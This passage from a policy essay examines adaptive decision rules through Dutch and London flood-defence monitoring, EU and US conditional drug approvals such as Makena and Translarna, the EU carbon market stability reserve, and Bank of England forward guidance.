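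Dutch analysts asked which indicators would show a trend soonest. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes a test on artificial records, some for today's climate and some for a world 4 °C warmer by 2100. In half of the warming records, the test detected a trend in the yearly rainfall deficit, a measure of drought, between about 2025 and 2035. Detecting a trend in average summer river flow took until 2035–2045, while a signal from sea level was likely before 2035. Peak river flows cause the floods, but they vary so much from year to year that analysts can hardly detect a trend in time. A fall in summer flow can serve as a substitute, because the scenario with lower summer flow also has higher winter peaks.

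Analysts can detect a trend sooner if they accept more false alarms. They usually count a trend as real if chance alone would produce one that strong no more than 5 per cent of the time. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest calling a trend a moderate signal if that figure is up to 15 per cent, and a weak one if it is up to 25 per cent. A weak signal might be enough to start a study, while ordering a large flood defence would normally require a strong one. But if the defence would take 20 or 30 years and projections agree with the trend, Haasnoot and colleagues think planners could reasonably act on a weak signal.

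*How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* notes that the field had no criteria for judging an indicator before relying on it, and proposes four: relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. The last two conflict, because a planner who adds indicators to avoid missing anything has more readings to reconcile when they disagree.

### London moves its deadlines

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan covers tidal flooding in London and along the estuary. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, developed it with partners, and the environment ministry approved it in 2012. London's main defence is the Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river that has been in service since 1983. The plan's long-term options include a new barrier, improvements to the present one, and higher defences upstream and downstream (London Climate Change Partnership, *Tackling tidal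 flood risk*, 2023).

The Environment Agency watches ten indicators for its Thames Estuary plan, from sea level and river flows to people and property, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). It checks them every five years and updates the plan every ten, as set out in its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

The agency has kept to this cycle better than most of the US agencies that McCray and colleagues studied. It published monitoring reviews in 2016 and 2021, and added a summary of the 15-year review in August 2026, according to the update log of the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). But the schedule has slipped somewhat. In the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), staff were preparing for a ten-year review of the plan in 2020, but the updated plan came out in 2023.

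The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews* says the 2021 review found that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated over the last few decades. Near Tower Bridge, the sea level has risen by an average of about 5 mm a year since 1993, according to the conservation charity ZSL. The review also found that most defences were still in good condition but were deteriorating faster because of climate change, and that the agency needed to understand better how it would manage the barrier and its closures. According to the agency, the plan benefits 1.42 million people.

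In 2023 the Environment Agency moved the deadline for adapting the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier forward by 15 years, to 2050, and the deadline for deciding the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* also confirms that all the options for replacing the barrier stay open until then. The switch to a new or improved barrier has not happened yet, but the revised deadlines are good evidence that regular monitoring can change a flood plan's timetable long before anything fails.

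The new deadlines are dates, though, and the agency set them by judgement. It monitors conditions in the estuary and works out at each review how they affect the deadlines. In the terms of the first section, this is scheduled review with a map of options, rather than a state-contingent rule. This lets the agency consider evidence that nobody listed in 2012, but a later review could also push the dates back. The Environment Agency's *Aims and objectives* warns that the preferred option and timeline "may change as this Plan adapts to future changes".

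Wear on the Thames Barrier may already be forcing a further change. RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from August 2026, in which unnamed officials said the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 instead of lasting until 2070. Its gates have closed more than 220 times, including 50 times in 2013–14, and may close 50 times a year by 2035. Frequent use wears the gates out and leaves less time for repairs.

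The officials' estimate is anonymous and second-hand, but if correct, it would make the timetable tight. The 2012 plan left 20 years between a decision in 2050 and the end of the barrier's expected life in 2070. If the barrier wears out between 2050 and 2060, a decision in 2040 leaves 10 to 20 years. A planner who tracked only sea level against the height of the gates would have missed this problem. The agency also monitors the condition of the defences, so it might catch the problem in its reviews.

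The options still have to cover a wide range of futures. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports on a study by Britain's Met Office and the University of Bristol, which projects that the sea around Britain will rise 0.4 to 0.6 m by 2100 and 1.2 to 1.8 m by 2300. In the study's worst case, with unstable ice sheets, the rise exceeds 15 m by 2300. That averages about 55 mm a year, eleven times the recent rate near Tower Bridge. At that rate, a measure with a 30-year lead time would need a margin of more than 1.6 m.

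### The Dutch watch for trends

The Delta Programme, the Dutch national plan for flood protection and fresh water, has a firm legal base in the Delta Act, which resulted from a government commission's 2008 recommendations. Dutch law also sets a safety standard for each area enclosed by dikes, for example that a critical water level should occur no more than once in 1,250 years. Engineers can use this standard to identify a dike's tipping point, when it no longer meets the standard.

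The near-term measures include stronger dikes, wider river beds, sand to maintain the beaches, and more pumps to drain the IJsselmeer into the sea. Later options include raising the lake's water level and dividing the Rhine's water differently between its branches. For fresh water, the programme planned to enlarge a supply channel near Gouda to carry 15 cubic metres a second, with the option of increasing this to 24 if salt water moves further inland.

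A Signal Group of ten experts watches for developments that might call for the next measure or a change of plan. Haasnoot and colleagues, who describe the group's work in a 2018 paper, wanted indicators that were measurable, timely, reliable, convincing and suited to the way institutions make decisions. An indicator with all of these qualities is hard to find. Global mean sea level is likely to show a trend earlier than the gauges on the Dutch coast, but Dutch officials may find it less persuasive than trouble with their own defences. The group therefore also planned to track how often the storm-surge barriers close, how much sand the coast needs each year, and the number of winter days when the IJsselmeer cannot drain. The list of indicators names who should collect the data for most of them.

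The Delta Act does not make these indicators triggers for action. As of 2018, the programme's analysts looked for a trend or a change in frequency and had set no values at which anyone had to act. By then, the Signal Group had given early warnings of faster sea-level rise and heavier rainfall. The programme responded to the sea-level warnings by commissioning research into the consequences of faster rise, but did not speed up or change any measure.

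Research may well have been the right response to a weak signal, but without a written trigger value, outsiders cannot tell whether the programme is being prudent or putting things off. Some people the analysts consulted doubted that the signal system added anything, since the programme already used scenarios and updated its plans every six years.

### The case against, and the replies

Planners have made few switches so far, so there is little proof that adaptive pathways work. London still has its old barrier, and the Delta Programme's early signals led to studies. Haasnoot and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2013, quoting an earlier work on planning: "nothing done in the short term can 'prove' the efficacy of a planning methodology". Watching one plan for many years would not prove it either, because nobody can run a rival plan on the same coast for comparison. Haasnoot and colleagues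 therefore rely on simulated cases, theory and the experience of planners.

The reply is fair but incomplete. At 5 mm a year, the Thames has risen only about 7 cm since 2012, so we would expect few switches even if the method works. But the evidence so far covers monitoring and replanning, and nobody has yet seen how governments behave when a pathway requires something expensive and unpopular.

Another criticism concerns lock-in. Keeler, McNamara and Irish (2018), in *Responding to sea level rise*, argue that existing policy delays bold adaptation, and that protection and property markets reinforce each other. When a town reduces its flood risk, the property market responds, which leaves more to protect. This resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, except that the levee is built first. On the town's map, the low wall might give developers decades to build on the land behind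 it. By the time the wall fails, the council may find every option except building the barrier politically impossible.

Haasnoot and colleagues can answer that exposing lock-in is a main purpose of the map. A town that sees that the wall would rule out the higher dike can decide against the wall, or reserve the land it will need later. They also advise planners to use routine maintenance to prepare for change, for example by replacing an old sluice with one that can cope with a higher lake. This deals well with engineering lock-in but does less about the houses, because the planning rules that keep land empty are themselves promises that a later council will want to break.

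The law can be an obstacle too. Lawrence, Bell and colleagues (2018), in *National guidance for adapting to coastal hazards and sea-level rise*, point out that existing planning and legal instruments aim at certainty and are static and tied to fixed periods. A trigger that might arrive in 2035 or 2065 fits badly into them. New Zealand's practical guidance, in the Deep South Challenge's *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate* (2021), lists a review of objectives at the signal and the next measure at the trigger. Guidance of this kind tells a council what it should do, but a council short of money can ignore it. (Whether a formula should make the switch instead of an official is the subject of a later section.)

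The 2018 paper by Haasnoot and colleagues addresses this by recommending that planners settle in advance which level of government will take each decision and who is responsible for what. The 2013 paper instead accepts politics as a real source of deep uncertainty and suggests having plans ready for moments when the public is willing to act, such as the aftermath of a dry year.

The 2018 paper also concedes that waiting for a signal may be too risky for the largest works. If a flood defence takes decades to build and finishing late would be disastrous, planners may have to decide before any indicator shows a clear trend. The triggers are therefore most dependable for small, quick measures, which a competent council could probably manage without a rule. The decision to build a storm-surge barrier may still depend on the kind of forecast the method was supposed to make less important.

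## Does adaptive licensing reverse course when a medicine disappoints?

Medicine has a record of actual changes of course that coastal planning lacks, because a drug trial usually produces results within a few years, while flood planners may wait decades for a trigger. By August 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 200 uses of cancer drugs on condition that later trials confirmed the benefit, and the European Union runs a similar scheme. Many of those trials have finished, and some have failed.

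### From one decision to several

A traditional drug licence is a single yes-or-no decision. Once a medicine is approved, doctors can prescribe it as a proven treatment to patients who could hardly get it outside a trial the day before, although the evidence has not changed. Hans-Georg Eichler, senior medical officer of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and his colleagues proposed an alternative in *Adaptive licensing* (2012). Regulators would acknowledge what they did not know, approve a medicine on early evidence, and then collect more data, reassess the medicine and revise the terms of its licence as often as necessary.

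Suppose a small trial suggests that a new drug helps people with the severe form of a muscle disease. The regulator could license it for those patients alone and require a larger trial. If the larger trial succeeds, the regulator opens the drug to milder cases. If it fails, the regulator narrows the licence or ends it. (Some AI developers release models to a restricted group first, as a later section describes.)

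A licensed medicine reaches the right patients only if someone pays for it and doctors prescribe it to them. *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (Eichler, Baird and colleagues, 2015) therefore widened the proposal to cover a medicine's whole life span. Before approval, the company, the regulator and the national bodies that advise on paying for medicines would agree what evidence the company would gather afterwards. Eichler and his colleagues expected this to ease the trade-off between early access and good evidence, and to make drug development less risky.

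EMA began testing the idea in March 2014 with companies that had medicines in development. According to EMA's *Adaptive pathways*, it received 62 applications, 18 of which led to detailed face-to-face meetings. Seven went on to formal scientific advice, six of them jointly with health technology assessment bodies, which help national health systems decide whether a medicine is worth paying for. EMA advised most applicants to take the traditional route.

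The final report, published in August 2016, concluded that regulators, assessment bodies, doctors and patients could agree in advance on a plan for gathering evidence. EMA decided to continue with the approach, as Brennan (2016) reported in *EMA to Continue Adaptive Pathways Program as Pilot Ends*, although it still had to work out how to collect reliable data outside clinical trials, how to involve patients in choosing candidates, and what part payers should play.

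The pilot ended before any of its medicines was licensed. It could show that the parties were able to agree on a plan, but not whether they would act on a bad result.

### What the critics expected to go wrong

In the same month, Davis, Lexchin and colleagues attacked the scheme in the medical journal BMJ, in *"Adaptive pathways" to drug authorisation* (2016). Their first objection was that early evidence is often wrong. Nearly half of the drugs that succeed in phase II trials, which are usually small, fail in the larger phase III trials, mostly because they are unsafe or do not work. A regulator who approved drugs after phase II would therefore be wrong about nearly half of them.

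EMA had already answered several of the same critics in a June 2016 letter, *Adaptive pathways* (2016). The agency said the standard for approval would stay the same, since a medicine's benefits would still have to outweigh its risks for a defined group of patients. It also intended to accept only the most promising candidates. Careful selection can do better than chance, but the agency would be selecting candidates using the early data that the critics distrusted.

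The critics also doubted that companies would finish the later trials on time. Davis and colleagues cited evaluations of conditionally approved drugs in the EU, in which the median confirmatory study took four years and half finished after substantial delays. Their starkest example was bedaquiline, a drug for resistant tuberculosis. EMA approved it in 2014 although trial data suggested a fivefold increase in the risk of death, and gave the company until 2022 to report on long-term mortality. EMA rejected the charge that companies neglect their commitments, citing its own 2011 study, which found compliance "generally very good". Both sides may be right, because a company can complete the study it promised but finish years late.

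The evidence on safety is also mixed. EMA cited an analysis in which medicines with special EU approvals for unmet needs had no more safety alerts or safety-related withdrawals than others. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that drugs that went through expedited routes in the United States have more often needed safety action later.

The sharpest dispute was over "real-world" data, meaning patient registries, health records and other data from outside randomised trials. Researchers use such data to compare people who took a drug with people who did not, but the two groups may differ in many other ways. Observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protects against dementia, but randomised trials contradicted them. Beate Wieseler of IQWiG, the German assessment body, told an EMA meeting in December 2016 that she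 could not see how "data that are inherently uncertain" would resolve uncertainty about a treatment's effect. According to Medical Xpress (2016), IQWiG had also complained that EMA was withholding the details of the seven test cases on grounds of commercial confidentiality. EMA maintained that randomised trials remain the best tool and that other data should supplement them where trials are not feasible.

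Davis and colleagues predicted that early approval would be hard to undo. Once companies and the press have called a drug a breakthrough, patients want it, and doctors are slow to give up treatments that large trials have discredited. EMA conceded that past experience had been disappointing but thought that better planning before launch would help. At the December meeting, recorded in EMA's *Adaptive Pathways Workshop*, a German payer asked for clear sanctions against companies that break their conditions. Eichler replied that a more likely problem was a company that kept its promise and got a bad result. He said the agency could already reassess such a medicine, but the scheme needed an exit strategy, which some people had called "adaptive disengagement".

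### Two schemes with legal force

Adaptive pathways never became a separate legal route. The closest equivalent in EU law is the *conditional marketing authorisation*, which dates from 2006. According to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*, it is open to medicines for seriously debilitating or life-threatening diseases, rare diseases and emergencies. The benefits must appear to outweigh the risks on the evidence so far, and the company must be likely to supply full data later. By the end of 2023 the EU had granted 89 of these authorisations, 42 of them in the previous four years.

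Each authorisation comes with *specific obligations*, studies that the company must deliver by set dates. The company must renew the authorisation every year until the data are complete, as *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* explains. EMA's committee of experts gives an opinion on each renewal, and the European Commission makes the binding decision.

Companies have often used the conditional route as a fallback. The committee's chair, Tomas Salmonson, told the 2016 meeting that many had asked for it late in the assessment, when they could see they would not get a standard licence. When the parties improvise a contingent rule in the last weeks of a negotiation, they are unlikely to choose its trigger carefully.

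The American scheme, *accelerated approval*, began in 1992. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. The FDA approves a drug for a serious disease because of its effect on a *surrogate endpoint*, which can be measured sooner than the outcome patients care about. In cancer this is usually the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The FDA must consider the surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and the company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, the FDA can propose to withdraw approval, and the company can ask for a hearing before the agency's leaders decide. On average the scheme has brought important drugs to market about three years earlier.

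In the terms of the first section, the indicator in both schemes is the result of the confirmatory trial. Their defaults differ. An American approval continues until the FDA takes it away, while a European one lapses unless the Commission renews it, which ought to make reversal easier in Europe. (Whether expiry dates are a good device in general is a question for the next section.)

Under both schemes, however, a failed trial leads to a fresh assessment of all the evidence, not automatic withdrawal of the approval. The company can argue that it was the wrong trial, and the regulator must still decide whether the approval should stand.

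### How many conditions were met

Most of the evidence on follow-through comes from cancer drugs, which account for more than 80 per cent of accelerated approvals in the United States. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) traced what happened to every such approval for a cancer drug between 1992 and 2022. The newest European figures come from *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, by Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026).

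| | US accelerated approval | EU conditional authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 167 uses of 113 cancer drugs, approved 1992–2022 | 26 cancer medicines, authorised 2017–2022 |
| Date of count | August 2024 | 31 March 2025 |
| Converted to a regular licence | 102 (61%) | 10 (38%) |
| Withdrawn | 31 (19%) | 2 (8%) |
| Still conditional | 34 (20%) | 14 (54%) |
| Median time | 3.1 years to conversion, 3.8 years to withdrawal | 4.5 years to either |

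The American medians cover only cases the FDA had settled by 2024. Leaving out the 34 open cases makes the typical wait look shorter than it is. The European median accounts for open cases. The European medicines are also more recent, so many have had less time to finish.

Of the 14 open European cases in the table, ten had not yet reached the last due date set at approval. The other four were overdue, including the breast-cancer drug trastuzumab deruxtecan, whose date had passed three years earlier. Tibau and colleagues count that drug among the American scheme's great successes, so an overdue condition does not necessarily mean the medicine is bad. Of the ten medicines that had converted, six did so 7 to 15 months after the due date, a delay that includes the time EMA needed to assess the data.

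The deadlines are generous. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues found that the median time from authorisation to the last due date was almost four years, and that nine of the 26 medicines had more than five. A company can therefore meet every deadline while patients take an unconfirmed drug for five years.

Canada's similar scheme has a weaker record. *Lessons from Canada's notice of compliance with conditions policy* counted 25 drugs that, in May 2022, had held a conditional licence for at least four years without meeting their conditions. Five others had already converted to standard approval in the United States but remained conditional in Canada for no clear reason. No one was contesting those five, so inertia alone can stop a regulator from acting, even when the evidence favours the drug.

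American withdrawals have become more common, with 24 of the 31 falling in the five years before August 2024. In 12 cases the drug had shown no benefit, in ten there were concerns about safety or efficacy, and in nine the confirmatory data never came. Withdrawal took longer when the confirmatory trial was not yet running at approval, with a median of 7.3 years compared with 3.8 years when it was.

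Twenty-three per cent of the American cases with a final outcome ended in withdrawal, much lower than the failure rate of nearly half that Davis and colleagues cited for phase III trials. The FDA may pick its candidates well, or it may accept confirmatory trials that prove too little. There is some evidence for the second explanation. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials behind the conversions showed that patients lived longer. On a benefit scale used by European cancer doctors, 46 of the 98 trials that could be scored rated high and 23 rated low.

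The figures support a reasonable case for early approval. The FDA converted more than three uses to full approval for every one that it or the maker withdrew, and nearly half of the scored trials confirmed a substantial benefit for patients who would otherwise have waited years. But the 61 per cent conversion rate overstates how often the drugs succeeded, because some passed a test that was too easy.

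### Makena

In February 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injectable version of the hormone progesterone, for women pregnant with one baby who had already had a spontaneous preterm birth. The evidence was a small study in which the drug seemed to reduce early births, and the FDA required the maker to run a larger one.

The larger study did not confirm a benefit. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval of Makena in 2020, and the company, by then Covis Pharma, asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. In April 2023, the agency's commissioner and chief scientist withdrew approval of the drug and its generic copies with immediate effect. This was two and a half years after the proposal, according to *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023).

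The drug had been on the market for 12 years. FDA staff had concluded during the dispute that there was no reason to keep it available, since it had no confirmed benefit and could cause blood clots, depression and allergic reactions. No better treatment was available. The commissioner, Robert Califf, called it "tragic" that researchers had still not found a drug that prevents preterm birth, but the FDA held that approval requires a favourable balance of benefit and risk, regardless of need.

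Fortune (2023) reported that the FDA had never before formally forced such a drug off the market. In earlier cases, makers withdrew their drugs once the agency made clear that it intended to order removal. The threat is therefore usually enough, and most withdrawals need no hearing. But a maker can choose to fight, as Covis did, and Covis kept selling its drug for another two and a half years.

### Translarna

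Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a rare and eventually fatal genetic disease that destroys boys' muscles. About a decade ago, patients had almost no treatments. Translarna (ataluren) is meant to help cells read past one type of mutation and make the missing muscle protein. The EU authorised it conditionally on 31 July 2014, and its maker, PTC Therapeutics, committed to confirming that it worked.

The first confirmatory trial failed, but its data suggested that boys whose walking was already in steady decline might respond better. In 2016 EMA's committee asked for a second trial concentrating on them. This was defensible, because a new trial is the right way to check a hint of benefit in a subgroup. Such a hint is weak evidence on its own, since a researcher who looks at enough subgroups will usually find one that did well by chance. Meanwhile the Commission kept renewing the licence every year,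 and *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* put the cost of treatment at more than €200,000 a year per patient.

The second trial enrolled 360 patients, of whom 185 belonged to the group expected to benefit most. The test was how far a patient could walk in six minutes. After 72 weeks, the boys in that group who took Translarna had lost about 82 metres on average, and those on placebo had lost about 90. If the drug had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 36 per cent of the time.

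On 14 September 2023 the committee recommended against renewal. EMA's *Translarna* and later court reports give the sequence that followed:

- On 25 January 2024, after PTC had asked for a re-examination, the committee confirmed its opinion.
- In May 2024 the Commission, instead of adopting the opinion, asked the committee whether the data were comprehensive enough and whether further real-world evidence changed the picture. A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in March had also led EMA to convene a new group of neurology experts and repeat part of the procedure.
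- On 27 June 2024 the committee again advised against renewal, and PTC asked for another re-examination.
- In October 2024 the committee gave its fourth negative opinion.
- On 28 March 2025 the Commission refused to renew the licence.

PTC's best argument rested on two patient registries. Boys in the one whose members took Translarna seemed to keep walking for longer than boys in the other, who did not take it. But the untreated boys had been followed between 2006 and 2016 and the treated ones between 2015 and 2022, and the groups differed in other ways as well. EMA decided that this comparison could not outweigh two failed randomised trials. PTC complained, in PTC Therapeutics' *CHMP Maintains Negative Opinion on Translarna™ Reexamination* (2024), that the committee had relied on one subgroup in one trial instead of the totality of the evidence. (It was the subgroup that the second trial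 had been designed to test.)

The critics of 2016 feared that real-world data would let companies keep weak drugs on the market. In this case the data did prolong the dispute, since they were part of the Commission's reason for sending the case back. The committee then had to review, among other things, a pooled analysis of trials it had already seen and a survey of 12 clinicians' opinions of the drug (EMA, 2024). But EMA did not lower its standard, and it reached the same conclusion all four times.

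The licence ended ten years and eight months after it began and 18 months after the first negative opinion. The yearly expiry gave little protection during the dispute, because the licence remained valid until the Commission decided. In that respect the European default worked much like the American one.

PTC Therapeutics (2025) noted that individual EU countries could still allow the drug's use after the Commission's refusal. France stopped paying for it by a decision of 17 June 2025, according to Institut de Myologie's *DMD* (2025). In Britain, outside the EU, the charity Duchenne UK reported that the health service was still allowed to use it. The day after the refusal, mothers of boys with the disease founded an association in Italy, which sued to have the refusal annulled (ALTIUS, *EU General Court bars patient association from challenging medicine authorisation refusal*). The EU's General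 Court declared the action inadmissible on 12 January 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *The GCEU denies standing to a patients' association* (2026).

Reversal in Europe can be faster. Belantamab mafodotin, a drug for multiple myeloma, received its conditional licence in August 2020 and lost it in December 2023, after the committee recommended against renewal.

### Why withdrawal is harder than refusal

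Withdrawing a drug, unlike refusing a new one, takes it away from patients who may be convinced that it works. Families find this hard to judge. In the Translarna trial, a boy on the drug typically lost about 82 metres of walking distance in under a year and a half, and his parents could not see that he would probably have lost about as much without it. EMA heard from parents throughout its review. At the 2016 meeting, Rafal Swierzewski of the European Cancer Patients Coalition had argued that patients and their doctors should make the final decision and be free to accept a higher risk. That is a serious argument about risk, but it is weaker when the drug has failed its trials and other people are paying for it.

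This is the same problem as in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. Before approval, everyone can agree that a drug should be withdrawn if it later fails its trial. Once thousands of people depend on the drug, or believe they do, withdrawing it looks much crueller, and a company that expects the regulator to hesitate has less reason to finish the trial quickly.

The company also earns money while it waits. If a hypothetical 500 patients take a drug that costs €200,000 a year, the company makes €150 million in sales during an 18-month dispute, far more than lawyers and new analyses cost. It has a reason to finish its trial quickly only if it expects the trial to succeed. The American data fit this pattern. Trials that showed a high benefit led to regular approval after a median of 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 years for the rest. But a large benefit also takes less time to detect, which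 could also explain the difference. Either way, Tibau and colleagues advise doctors and patients to treat a late confirmatory trial as a warning.

The burden of proof also shifts in practice, although it legally stays with the company. EMA concluded that Translarna's effectiveness had "not been confirmed", and the FDA concluded that Makena was no longer shown to be effective. Neither agency had to prove that the drug was useless, which hardly any trial could do. The eight-metre difference for Translarna was consistent with either no effect or a small one. The company can therefore always offer another subgroup or registry, and the regulator has to explain why each falls short. In 2014, the same sort of uncertainty had been a reason to let patients have the drug while the company learned more.

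### The American reform of 2022

In December 2022 the US Congress allowed the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial for an accelerated approval be "underway prior to approval, or within a specified time period" afterwards. Congress was trying to shorten what the example of the town's dike called the lead time, by starting work on the next decision before the first one took effect.

The record before the reform suggests that this should help. Among drugs that eventually converted, the median time to regular approval was 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running and 5.6 years if it was not. The reform is unlikely to save the whole difference, because companies may start trials early when they have a good drug, and the faster result would then be partly due to the drug's quality. Also, of the 133 uses that had converted or been withdrawn by 2024, 100 already had a trial under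 way at approval, so the new power mainly affects the remaining quarter.

The FDA then issued draft guidance in March 2023 on designing better trials for cancer drugs seeking accelerated approval. Under the guidance, results should be clinically meaningful as well as statistically significant, although Tibau and colleagues note that what counts as "clinically meaningful" remains unclear. The reform alone cannot explain the rise in withdrawals, because most of them occurred in a five-year period that began in 2019.

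The cohort studies published so far cover approvals only through 2022, so they cannot measure the new rule's effect. The median time to conversion is about three years, so the first drugs approved under the rule are only now reaching the point where half might be expected to have an answer. A fair test will also have to include slow cases, as some earlier withdrawals took more than seven years.

Starting a trial earlier brings disappointing results sooner but does not make anyone act on them. Makena stayed approved for two and a half years after the FDA's own experts had decided against it. The 2022 act also provides for faster withdrawals, but a legal commentary on JD Supra about the long Makena case predicted that makers would still have an adequate opportunity to propose solutions before losing their approval.

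## Should a formula, an official or an expiry date make the switch?

Makena and Translarna both stayed on the market while officials deliberated. People who write a contingent rule can choose a different default.

With an *automatic formula*, such as the coastal town's self-starting dike levy, the switch happens unless somebody stops it. If the ordinance instead requires an *official's finding*, the switch doesn't happen until the water authority certifies the gauge reading. With an *expiry date*, whoever wants the current policy to continue must get it renewed. For example, the town could let people build behind the old dike for 20 years, after which building would stop unless the council voted to renew the permission.

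### A formula for the carbon market

The European Union's carbon market has used a formula since 2019. Companies that run power stations, factories, aircraft or ships must hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments give some allowances away and auction the rest, and companies can save unused ones for later years. After the economic crisis of 2008, companies built up such a large surplus that they had little reason to invest in cutting emissions.

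The EU responded with the *market stability reserve*, which changes the number of allowances that governments auction. Its indicator is the surplus, roughly all the allowances issued since 2008 minus all the emissions since then, leaving out allowances already in the reserve. The Commission publishes this figure every year, and the rest is arithmetic. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) gives the current rules:

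- If the surplus is above 1,096 million, governments put 24 per cent of it into the reserve over 12 months by auctioning fewer allowances.
- If it is between 833 and 1,096 million, they put in only the part above 833 million.
- If it is between 400 and 833 million, they do nothing.
- If it is below 400 million, they auction an extra 100 million from the reserve.

These odd numbers follow from the original design. In 2015 the intake rate was 12 per cent of the surplus, and governments withheld nothing if that came to less than 100 million allowances, as it does when the surplus is below 833 million. At 1,096 million, 24 per cent of the surplus equals the surplus minus 833 million. Until legislators added the middle band in 2023, governments withheld 200 million allowances if the surplus was 834 million but none if it was 832 million.

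The formula has responded to events its drafters did not list. During 2020, the first year of the pandemic, the surplus rose from 1,385 million to 1,579 million allowances. Governments then withheld more than 378 million allowances, according to the European Commission's *ETS Market Stability Reserve to reduce auction volume* (2021). That was about 46 million more than the earlier surplus would have required. At the end of 2025 the surplus was 1,023 million, so governments are withholding 190 million between September 2026 and August 2027. By the end of that period, the surplus figure used for the decision will be 20 months old.

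Legislators have left the formula alone much less than the word "automatic" suggests.

| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The EU created the reserve, with an intake rate of 12 per cent. |
| 2018 | Legislators doubled the rate to 24 per cent until 2023. They also provided that, from 2023, allowances in the reserve beyond the previous year's auction volume would become invalid. |
| 2023 | In two separate acts, they extended the 24 per cent rate to 2030, fixed the cancellation threshold at 400 million, added the middle band, and brought aviation and shipping into the count. |
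| 2026 | The European Parliament backed a cancellation threshold of 700 million. The Commission proposed returning to a 12 per cent rate from 2028 and lowering the other thresholds by 4 per cent a year from 2029. |

The 2018 change came before the reserve had taken in any allowances. Cancellation has been the most troublesome part. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) puts the historical surplus at 917 million allowances. By the end of 2024, governments had placed 2.7 billion allowances in the reserve, on top of 900 million they had held back earlier, and 3.2 billion of the total had become invalid. The Commission now expects allowances to be scarce from the mid-2030s and wants a larger stock to release, so in April 2026 it proposed to stop cancelling them altogether.

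Governments and Parliament reached a compromise on 20 October to keep cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve, but only those above 700 million, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reported. Parliament backed the deal in November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*.

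This dispute is the best test so far of how the formula holds up under political pressure. By spring 2026, politicians were calling for the EU to weaken the carbon market heavily or even suspend it. The April proposal left the intake rate and the thresholds for withholding unchanged, which Energy Connects' *EU Offers Carbon Market Concessions to Tame Energy Prices* described as less aggressive than some traders had expected. On 1 June, with the argument still going on, the Commission published the surplus and applied the existing rule, so withholding 190 million allowances required no new political decision.

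The July proposal went further and would halve the reserve's intake rate, according to *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) from ICAP, a partnership of governments with carbon markets. The Commission says the reserve has to suit a shrinking market, which is plausible, but industry was also complaining about energy costs at the time. A formula moves the pressure from the official who reads the indicator to the legislators who can change the parameters.

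The formula has worked less well when its own indicator was wrong. Airlines used allowances from the common pool, but the count of the surplus left out their net demand from 2012 to 2023. According to ICAP, including it would lower the count by about 173 million. When the surplus is in the middle band, governments withhold one extra allowance for each one counted by mistake. With the correction, the surplus at the end of 2025 would have been about 850 million, and governments would be withholding about 17 million allowances instead of 190 million. The Commission proposes to make the correction from 2028.

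The indicator also depends on what companies do. A company that expects allowances to become scarce has a reason to emit less now and save more allowances. These add to the surplus, so governments withhold more and make allowances even scarcer.

### Two central banks and a misleading indicator

The Bank of England used a trigger that only prompted a decision. In August 2013 it said it did not intend to raise its interest rate from 0.5 per cent until unemployment had fallen from 7.8 to 7 per cent. The Bank wanted to reassure borrowers that a recovery would not immediately make loans more expensive. Rates were unlikely to rise before the second half of 2016, according to City AM's *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*, which calculated that the economy would first need about 750,000 more jobs.

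The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013) lists three exceptions to the promise, which the Bank called "knockouts". The guidance would end if the rate-setting committee thought inflation was more likely than not to be at least half a point above its 2 per cent target 18 to 24 months ahead, if the public's medium-term inflation expectations were no longer firmly anchored, or if the Bank's financial stability committee judged that low rates posed a significant threat.

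The committee had committed to wait before raising rates, but neither the threshold nor the knockouts required it to raise them. The Bank of England's *BoE provides explicit guidance regarding the future conduct of monetary policy* (2013) states that even a breached knockout carried "no presumption" of an immediate increase. Economics Online's *Forward guidance* notes that the Bank insisted 7 per cent was a "threshold" and not a "trigger".

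The Bank's governor, Carney, defended the choice of unemployment as the indicator in a letter. He argued that it was reliable and well understood, and that nobody knew how far productivity would recover towards its trend from before the financial crisis, which it was well below. If productivity recovered quickly, firms could produce more without hiring many people, so unemployment would fall slowly and rates would stay low for longer. In his view, that was the right response to an economy with room to grow.

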